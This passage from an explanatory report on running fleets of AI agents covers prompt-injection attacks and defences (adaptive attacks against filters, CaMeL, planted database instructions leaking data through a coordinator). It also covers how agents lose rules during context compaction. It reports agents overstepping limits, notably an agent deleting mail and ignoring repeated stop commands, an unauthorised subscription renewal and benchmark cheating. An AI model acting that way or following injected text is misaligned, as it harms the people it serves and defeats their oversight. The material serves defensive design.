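The frequency of attacks is much less certain outside the skill marketplaces. Few of the incidents behind OWASP's 2026 ranking involved prompt injection, possibly because attackers have easier methods. A stolen password or a malicious package works reliably, while an injection has to get past a model that resists most attempts and is useful only if the agent has access to something worth taking. If so, the risk should grow as more agents gain access to money.

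The other explanation is that operators do not recognise successful attacks. In the price-list example, the agent used valid credentials and finished its normal work. Even an operator who found the email with the list might blame a model error, especially if the agent had since compacted its context and the original message no longer appeared alongside the action.

Scans of published software avoid this problem because they don't depend on a victim noticing the attack. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or manipulated tool descriptions. Among the flagged skills, 44% had instructions to send data out. None ran code during installation or import, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code at installation would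 have missed them.

But these are shares of components that Ox had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all skills is hostile. Ox also sells security products. A separate scan cited by Li and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, but a vulnerability can be an honest mistake. None of these figures covers email or ordinary web pages, which most agents read far more often than they install skills.

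The claim that attacks are rare is therefore hard to defend for skills and unproven for mail and the web. A lack of reports would be reassuring only if operators could usually recognise a successful injection. If a company's fleet suffers an average of two successful injections a month and its monitoring catches one in ten, the company will see no alert in about 82% of months.

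## Defences against injected instructions

Some defences, such as training, filters and warnings in the prompt, make a model less likely to follow a hostile instruction. Others, such as narrow permissions, isolation and approval, limit what the agent can do if it follows one. Only testing can show how well a filter works, but a mail server set to block messages to unknown recipients will block them regardless of what the model has read.

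### Making a hijack less likely

Operators can easily add two measures to the resistance that models acquire in training. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text to make its origin clear to the model. Sandwiching repeats the real task after the outside text. Operators can also run a classifier, a separate model that inspects incoming text and blocks or removes anything that looks like an attack.

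A classifier can also block useful work. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. A guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed legitimate tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32, a drop of more than 40%. An operator who measured only attacks would not notice that drop.

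False alarms matter more in a fleet that reads all day. Suppose again that 4 of the 4,000 items the trading company's agents read each day are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of hostile items but also flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 4 hostile items and 40 harmless ones a day. More than 90% of its alerts would be false.

The filter still helps. If the model follows one hostile item in 1,000, adding the filter lengthens the average wait for a successful injection from 250 days to 5,000. The 5,000-day figure assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, but an attacker who can test messages against both before sending one may find a message that gets past both.

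### What adaptive attacks showed

The classic evidence against relying on such defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences, ranging from added prompts to retraining the model on known attacks. Some targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

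Those original tests mostly used fixed sets of attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They generated candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks against spotlighting and sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

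Models have since become better at resisting injected instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on small groups of agents protected only by the model's own training. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 runs with GPT-4.1, in 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, and cite a large public competition from March 2026 in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

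The 90% success rates therefore no longer describe the best current models, as the failed adaptive attacks on OpenAI's always-on agents also suggest. But a low score against fixed attacks is still weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it. An operator who buys a filter should ask whether anyone has tried to break that particular filter.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

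In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into a privileged model, which chooses the actions, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never reads the untrusted text, so instructions hidden there cannot redirect it. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a working design based on this idea.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to the warehouse manager. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

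1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends the date to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable that the privileged model cannot see.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date.
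4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the operator's security policies. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.
5. If the check passes, the interpreter sends the message.

If the email also contains a hidden request to forward the price list, the program won't forward it, because it has no step that fetches or sends a price list. The hidden text can at most change the value returned as the date. Security researchers use the term control-flow integrity for this property, which means that untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan.

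Untrusted data can still affect which planned action the agent takes. If the program reorders the goods whenever a delivery is late, a false date can trigger an unnecessary order. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They built a CaMeL agent that works through a graphical screen, then placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement.

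### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

A plan written in advance cannot include a step that the agent learns it needs only after reading the data. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners seem to lose less, although the trend was not perfectly consistent in the study's second benchmark.

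These tests had CaMeL's security policies switched off, so they measured only the effect of separating the plan from the data. Switching the policies on can further reduce the number of tasks completed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but it was large with both models.

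CaMeL is less suited to tasks on a graphical screen. Foerster and colleagues retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance on such tasks. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because each plan had to cover every screen the agent might encounter.

An operator who leaves the policies off so that agents can complete more tasks gives up much of the protection against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that disguise text from an untrusted field as part of a trusted one, so that the agent performs the right action with the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone, and 23.1% with normal policies added. A strict version, which also tracked how data influenced the choice between branches, stopped all the attacks,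 but complete policies are much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark.

Other designs may lose fewer tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable. With its checks always on, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports similar protection from a system that checks the agent's code for forbidden data flows and does not need a separate planner. That system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL.

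The file-replacement attack matters to any company that pays invoices. If an employee asks an agent to pay the attached invoice, the bank details in the attachment are both untrusted data and part of the instruction. Separating the plan from the data cannot reveal a forged invoice, so the company has to compare each invoice with its own purchase order and supplier records.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

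In a fleet, one agent's output often becomes another agent's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its written request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

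Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and another for anything derived from a tool result, which the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter blocks any attempt to put tool data into the instruction channel. In the multi-CaMeL paper's benchmark, average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

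The guarantee covers fleets in which each agent takes orders from a single parent. It does not yet cover agents that write to each other freely or share a folder, as the trading company's do. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written in 2026 by McKerchar of the security company Sophos, also reports that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL. McKerchar therefore advises operators to assume that an attacker will eventually control the model and to limit the damage with other software.

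### The Rule of Two in the example fleet

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule that needs no new software. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

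An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta because C also includes actions such as payments and deletions.

All 20 of the trading company's agents break the rule, because each reads mail and web pages, can see company data and can spend money. Most do not need all three abilities. Suppose the company divides the jobs as follows.

| Job | Agents | Properties the job needs | Change |
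|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices on the web | 6 | A and C | Remove the mailbox, company files and payment account |
| Reorder stock from warehouse records | 2 | B and C | Remove mail and web access |
| Answer suppliers' questions | 10 | A and B, with limited C | Allow mail only to known suppliers, or have a person approve each reply |
| Pay invoices that arrive by mail | 2 | A, B and C | Split each into a reader and a payer |

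Only the two invoice agents need to be split into a reader and a payer, and even this would be unnecessary if a person approved every payment. Without that approval, the reader would open the invoice and fill in fixed fields for the supplier number, order number and amount. Ordinary software would compare these fields with the purchase order and take the bank account from the company's own records. The payer would then receive only the checked fields.

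If the reader could send the payer a free-text note, the payer would again be processing untrusted input and the split would no longer protect it. If the reader can only fill in fixed fields, the payer has so little to interpret that an ordinary payment program could probably replace it.

The shared supplier folder creates the same problem. If a price-comparison agent copies text from a website into it, the stock agents that read the folder also gain property A. Memory can also carry untrusted text. Meta's rule applies to a single session, but a note an agent saves today may enter the context of a session next week. The company has to treat both the folder and memory as untrusted unless it controls who writes to them.

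Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still cause harm. A price-comparison agent could submit unwanted forms, and a supplier agent could write a misleading summary. Mail restrictions also fail if an attacker takes over a known supplier's account, since the agent could send the price list there. The rule is still the best starting point for a small operator, because it removes the most damaging combinations without requiring anyone to predict the form of an attack.

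### Permission checks outside the model

Splitting the agents works only if something enforces the division. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes architecture, agents have no direct route to the systems they manage. Every tool call goes through a gateway, which checks the agent's identity, the user it is acting for, the tool and the inputs. Checking inputs matters because the same payment tool can send $200 to a known supplier or $20,000 to a stranger. The system that carries out the action repeats some of the checks, in case the gateway is misconfigured or the agent finds a way around it.

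The architecture also divides tools by risk. In production, an agent can read data and propose changes on its own, but it needs approval to make a change and cannot delete a running service. The trading company could similarly let its agents search records and draft orders freely, require approval before they pay a new supplier, and block them from deleting customer files.

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. This limits the damage from ordinary mistakes as well as from injected instructions. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave a GPT-5.1 agent a task that needed only file access, and in 4 of 10 runs it also used a command-line tool that could do far more. In a separate test with instructions hidden in project files, the agent behaved unsafely in 9 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few for precise rates, but the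 results support removing access that seems unnecessary.

A sandbox does not by itself stop an agent from misusing tools it is allowed to use. Goel points out that a sandboxed agent may also be able to start a software deployment that runs elsewhere with much broader permissions. The operator therefore has to check what each tool can trigger, as well as where the agent runs.

Network restrictions can stop stolen data from leaving. Podala Narasimha allows outgoing connections only to a short list of destinations, such as the model provider. This suits an agent that reorders stock, but an agent that compares prices has to visit unfamiliar websites. McKerchar warns that maintaining such lists for a whole fleet takes considerable work.

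Keys and passwords need separate protection. An agent can't reveal a key that never enters its context, so both authors keep keys in separate software that makes the authenticated request. McKerchar adds that this can fail if the agent chooses the web address, because a hijacked agent could send the request to an attacker's server and the software would attach the key. A tool that always contacts the same address avoids this.

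OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one system. An agent answering a question about a supplier's delivery could receive permission to read that supplier's orders for ten minutes, but this permission would not let it search for the price list. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent does not cancel credentials it has already received, so an operator responding to an attack has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

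Even a detailed payment rule can allow an unauthorised decision. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription and renews it to keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a new contract. The permission has to cover the purpose of a payment as well as the amount.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks, delays or costs. The argument for his architecture is that its main checks do not depend on the model's judgment. That argument is strong for actions the rules forbid, but much weaker for harmful actions they allow.

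### Tying approval to one exact action

A general "yes" in a chat is poor authorisation because the agent might apply it to a different action. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway pauses a risky call and shows a reviewer the exact inputs, a preview of the result, and who requested the call and why. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool and its inputs. The approval is valid only for that hash and expires after a set time. If the agent changes a payment's amount or account number, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

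The inputs have to include every detail the approval depends on, such as the amount and bank account for a payment. If the approved call is only "pay invoice 1182", someone could change the invoice after the approval without changing the fingerprint. The gateway should also accept each approval only once, or the agent could make the same payment twice before the approval expires.

OpenAI similarly recommends time-limited permissions and says reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. Its guidance does not require each approval to be tied to one exact call, so the stricter Kubernetes design is the better model for payments.

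The agent must also be unable to approve its own request. McKerchar recommends a passkey, which a person unlocks with a fingerprint or similar check on their own device. This proves that a person approved the request, but not that the person read it.

### When nobody is there to approve

Human approval works poorly for an always-on fleet. Overnight, a request either waits or goes through without review. During the day, reviewers who see many harmless requests may start approving them by habit. Goel, McKerchar and Podala Narasimha all warn of this, but none of them reports how often reviewers approve requests without reading them. Podala Narasimha proposes estimating this roughly from the number of requests and the time reviewers take.

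The number of requests can matter a lot. Suppose the trading company's agents make 200 requests a day and one in 5,000 is hostile. Reviewing them carefully, at 30 seconds each, takes 100 minutes a day, and the reviewer sees a hostile request about once every 25 days. If the reviewer falls into the habit of reading only one request in five carefully, four out of five hostile requests get through.

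Now suppose the company requires approval only for payments to new accounts, which make up 4 of the 200 daily requests and include all the hostile ones. The reviewer still sees a hostile request every 25 days, but it is now one in 100 instead of one in 5,000. The reviewer also has time to phone the supplier before approving each payment.

Requests that arrive at night can wait in a queue unless they are urgent, such as a request to cancel an order before dawn. If a third of the original 200 came in overnight, the reviewer would find about 67 in the morning and would probably rush through them. With the narrower rule, the reviewer would find one or two. The gateway should check prices and stock again before carrying out a queued request.

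An agent can go ahead with some actions if someone can reverse them later. It could schedule a payment for the following afternoon, giving the reviewer a morning to cancel it, or move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. Podala Narasimha applies the same idea to software, where agents propose changes that a person reviews and can later undo. But nobody can reliably take back a confidential email, and a reversible mistake becomes permanent if nobody notices it in time.

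Another model could review requests overnight. Meta is studying such oversight agents because, it says, human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background work. But the reviewing model may be vulnerable to the same hidden text. OpenAI says that advisory checks, including a model's review, should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

The safest way to prevent the most damaging actions is to give agents no ability to take them. The trading company could let only a person add new bank accounts, during office hours. At night, the agents could still pay existing suppliers for open orders, up to $500 per payment and $2,000 in total. If software outside the model enforces these limits, an attacker who completely controls an agent can misdirect at most $2,000 a night, and only to existing suppliers.

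## How an agent's configuration degrades over time

An agent that passed every test in March can work badly in October even though nobody attacked it and no single change looked like a mistake. System administrators know an older version of this problem as configuration drift. Suppose a company sets up ten identical web servers. Over the next year, one administrator raises a memory limit on one server, another installs an urgent fix by hand on three others, and neither records the change. Both changes solve a real problem, but an update that works on six servers may now fail on the other four. Administrators learned to keep the intended settings in a file and use software to check each server against it.

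That remedy works less well for agents because much of their configuration is prose. Unlike a memory limit, an instruction such as "be careful with large orders" has no exact value. Software can detect that someone changed the instruction, but not whether the agent now behaves worse. The agent can also edit its own configuration, as OpenClaw agents do with their operating instructions. And the model that interprets the text changes, so an agent can behave differently even when none of its files have changed.

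### Instruction files that keep growing

In March, after a late delivery, an employee of the trading company adds a rule to AGENTS.md that agents must confirm every delivery date with the supplier before telling a customer. In June, after a complaint about slow replies, a colleague adds a rule that agents must answer customers within ten minutes. Suppliers often take hours to reply, so an agent can't always follow both rules. Which one it breaks may depend on the rules' wording, their order in the file and the model.

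The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A file with *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 rules and 1,770 for 60. If one pair in 500 conflicts, the 10-rule file probably has no conflicts and the 60-rule file has three or four. People also hesitate to delete a rule when they no longer know why someone added it.

It is less clear that long files make agents worse in practice. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files on two sets of software tasks. The files consistently raised the cost and the number of steps. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to test more and explore more of the code. *Do Context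 Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, although it could not rule out effects smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

Both studies measured the effect of having a file at all, but neither followed a file as it grew or added contradictory rules to one. The studies are good evidence that instructions cost money, but weak evidence that accumulating them makes an agent less capable. Coding agents can also work out much of what they need from the code, whereas the trading company's agents can't learn who has to approve a payment by reading a mailbox.

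### Summaries that lose rules

A rule that exists only in the conversation can be lost each time the conversation is compacted. If each compaction drops a given rule with probability *p*, the rule survives *n* compactions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 2%, a rule has a 36% chance of surviving 50 compactions. Of ten such rules, an average of 3.6 survive, and the chance that all ten survive is about 1 in 24,000.

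This calculation assumes that losses are independent, that their probability is the same at every rewrite, and that a lost rule never returns. Real rules probably differ in how likely they are to be lost. If half of them are never lost and the other half each have a 4% chance of being lost at every rewrite, the average loss rate still starts at 2%, but 56% of the rules survive 50 rewrites.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured such losses in long programming tasks. Agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: they could not copy it, use the internet or base their version on the original. The rules appeared once, in the first message, and each compaction replaced the whole history with a summary. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The table compares the average results with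 what would happen if every compaction removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first.

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules left | Predicted at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | Under 1% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | Under 1% |

Rules disappeared much faster than in the 2% example, with 36% left after 10 compactions rather than after 50 compactions. But if they had kept disappearing at the initial rate, nearly all would have been gone by the tenth. Differences between models probably explain much of why more survived. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules from 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three. The later averages also come only from runs with many compactions, so they may represent a different mix of models.

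An operator who looked only at finished work could miss that the agents had lost their rules. The task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how much text the agents accumulated before each compaction. The agents could recover their progress from files on disk, but nothing on disk restated the rules. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not explain it.

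*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. The researchers told an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, they compacted the context and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted mail in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

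The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted mail. The agent deleted mail in 37% of the sessions where the rule was missing and 8% of those where it survived. When the researchers repeated the rule just after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. Keeping a rule in the context helps a great deal, but the model may still break it.

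In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. The team built some of these contexts by joining separate conversations on similar topics, which may have made the constraints easier to lose than in one continuous session. However, retention was also low for 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks, where the best method kept only 28.6%. Summaries of short contexts kept far more, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set-up.

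The results from ordinary use look less alarming. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 user constraints were kept in the next summary. Only 6% of the statements about what to build were lost, but so were 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If losses were independent, an instruction to leave something alone would have about a 25% chance of surviving three compactions. An instruction such as "Don't touch the customer file" is therefore among the riskiest to leave only in the conversation.

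### What happened in Summer Yue's inbox

In the best-known case of an agent losing a rule, Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent in February 2026 to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her real inbox, unlike the one she had used for testing, was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction when that happened.

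Her screenshot shows that the agent was running commands to remove old mail when she asked it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. One command targeted everything in the inbox older than February 15 that was not on a list of mail to keep. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them. Claims that the agent deleted everything are therefore probably exaggerated.

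Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on this case, and their results make Yue's explanation plausible, though it may be incomplete. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have pushed the agent to act once the rule against acting was gone. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new ones. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its turn, but we can't tell from her account.

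A single compaction caused this incident. An always-on agent goes through many compactions, and any of them could cause the same failure.

### Memories that affect unrelated decisions

Long-term memory can change an agent's decisions even when no rule is lost. Suppose the owner of the trading company mentions that she always books the cheapest flight, and the agent saves "prefers the cheapest option". Months later, when choosing a backup service for the customer records, the agent applies this accurate but irrelevant memory and picks the cheapest plan, which keeps copies for only a week.

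*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in 105 invented workplace scenarios. The scenarios covered seven fields, such as health care and finance, and five personal traits, such as impatience and thrift. In one, the agent has a memory that the user skims novels, and it has to choose how thoroughly to validate data before a large catalogue merge. The researchers ran each scenario five times with no personal memories, with neutral ones and with ones that expressed the trait. They then counted the critical settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it had without memories.

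If *r*ₙ is the share of critical settings that get worse with neutral memories and *r*_b the share with biased ones, the drift caused by the bias is

Δ = *r*_b − *r*ₙ

Across eight models, *r*ₙ ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 and *r*_b from 0.38 to 0.83. Software that stores and retrieves memories did not prevent the effect. It often removed the personal context and saved the preference as a general instruction, similar to the note about cheap flights.

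These rates come from deliberately bad cases. A language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, and some memories shared words with the settings they affected. Pairing the memories with different scenarios that shared none of those words reduced the drift from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Drift therefore still occurs when nobody tailors the memory to the task, but it can be much smaller.

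Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. When they tested samples, they produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones, which implies that about 14% of all the tools were vulnerable to a determined test. The experiment compared fixed sets of memories and did not follow an agent as it collected them. It therefore only indirectly supports the idea that degradation grows with memory, in that an agent that saves more preferences has more to misapply.

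Memories can also become inaccurate as an agent rewrites them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several summaries, the memory reads "loves very spicy food", and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. They propose measuring this drift with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

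*δ* = 1 − cos(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*))

Here *E*(*M*) is the embedding of the current memory, *E*(*K*) is that of an accurate record, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The measure is zero for identical texts and can't exceed 2. In practice, an unedited log of the original conversations can stand in for the accurate record.

If each rewrite adds at most *ε* of drift, *T* rewrites add at most *Tε*. Checking the memory against the log every *N* rewrites limits the drift to about *Nε*, plus any error the check leaves behind. With *ε* = 0.01 and one rewrite a day, the limit after a year without checks is 3.65, which exceeds the measure's maximum and is therefore uninformative. With weekly checks, it is about 0.07. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, and Lam and colleagues ran no experiments. A dangerous change may also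 produce only a small *δ*, since "pay new suppliers after approval" and "pay new suppliers without approval" may have similar embeddings.

### Skills, permissions and jobs that outlive their purpose

A skill can become wrong without anyone editing it. The trading company has a skill for reordering a product when the warehouse system shows a quantity below 40. The system used to count single items, but after an update it counts boxes of 24. An agent now reads a quantity of 30 and orders more, although the warehouse holds 720 items. The tool returns a valid number, the order goes through, and no log contains an error.

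*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 papers on agent skills, includes a final stage in a skill's life in which the operator watches the skill for drift and revises or retires it. It also cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. That loss is small and the benchmark did not test ageing, but the result suggests that a fleet can't count on improving by adding skills its agents write.

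Permissions accumulate because a missing permission makes an agent fail visibly, while an unused one causes no visible problem. For example, a company might let an agent export the customer file for an audit in April, then forget to withdraw the access when the audit ends in May. If the company grants three such permissions a month and removes one, 24 unneeded permissions accumulate each year. The agent's daily work looks the same, but a mistake or a hostile email in December can do more damage than it could have done in March.

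Scheduled jobs outlive their purpose in the same way. A job that emails the week's prices to a purchasing manager keeps running after she leaves for a competitor, if her address still works. OpenClaw can limit some jobs to the tools they had at creation, which stops an old job from gaining new tools but doesn't end it. The case for both mechanisms is based on experience with ordinary employee accounts and servers, which accumulate access and forgotten tasks for the same reasons.

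### Changes made by the provider

An agent can get worse even if its operator never edits a file, because the provider also makes changes. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
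| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium to reduce delays | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Older reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive |
| System prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | One evaluation fell by 3% |

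The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The second change passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The change also made the provider's cache less effective, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The third change had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the drop.

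The idle-session bug is a particular concern for always-on agents, which often resume a long conversation after sitting idle for hours. All three problems were in Claude Code and related products, so an operator who ran OpenClaw directly on Anthropic's API would have avoided them.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the infrastructure that runs its models, from which the API offered no protection. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for longer contexts, where the answers were worse. A routine change to how traffic was distributed on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two other faults in late August corrupted the models' choice of words, occasionally inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

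Even a 0.8% rate of misdirected requests matters to an agent that makes many calls. If those requests had been spread at random, about a third of all 50-call runs would have included at least one. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so fewer runs were affected, and those runs had repeated errors. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

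Both postmortems are unusually good evidence because they are first-hand accounts with dates and causes. But they are a company's account of its own failures, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. The postmortems show that a few separate, overlapping faults can seem to users like gradual decline.

### When change is an improvement

Whether a change counts as degradation depends on the standard used to judge it. In Anthropic's own tests, lower reasoning effort made answers slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Someone waiting at a frozen screen might have welcomed that change, but it is mostly a loss for an agent that works overnight, where extra speed matters little.

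Operators need to judge a configuration change by whether they would have approved it had they known, as well as by its results, because a harmful change can improve results. If an agent loses the rule "ask before you pay anyone new", it will finish more payments with fewer delays, and its success rate may rise. An owner who likes short emails would presumably approve if the agent learned to write shorter ones, but not if it applied the same preference to invoice checks and skipped half of them.

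An agent can't always tell drift from a legitimate update, a distinction Lam and colleagues call an open problem. If a supplier changes its address, a memory system that rejects everything inconsistent with its records will keep the old address, while one that accepts every new address will also accept mistakes. Some rules should also be forgotten, such as "use the temporary warehouse until June" once that date has passed, so a count of lost rules measures degradation only if those rules still apply.

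### Evidence from real fleets

The evidence for the individual mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that whole fleets slowly get worse. The experiments on compaction, memory and instruction files compare conditions over hours or days. The 44 coding sessions come from real use, but the analysis covered only the first summary after each set of constraints. None of these studies tracked one operator's agents for months on comparable tasks.

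Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the agent had begun editing code straight away instead of studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim, but that the symptoms match closely. The audit is evidence of a measurable decline in real work, but the provider's changes were the likely causes, so we can learn little from it about decline caused by an operator's own rules, memories and skills.

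Ordinary logs may not show that kind of decline. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) argue that a system can lose or misroute information between steps while every component reports success. They propose measures based on how strongly each message influences the next, but have not yet tested whether these detect real faults.

Better models can also hide the problem. Suppose the trading company's agents complete 80% of their tasks correctly. A new model would raise that rate to 88%, but a year of conflicting rules and stale skills lowers the rate by 5 points. The company sees 83% and concludes that its fleet is improving. It has lost more than half of the gain, and it would notice the loss only if it also ran the new model with last year's configuration.

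## Detecting and reversing degradation

Ordinary monitoring checks whether each call succeeded and whether the agent had permission to make it. An agent can pass both checks while ordering too much stock because of an outdated skill, or after losing the rule about asking before it pays anyone new. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can stay fully authorised and still become unsafe, because permission systems check each action without regard to earlier ones. To detect degradation, an operator has to compare the agent with a record from when it worked well.

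The cheapest comparison uses logs the operator already has. Marín and Chaudhary propose measuring how far the recent mix of actions has moved from a reference mix:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

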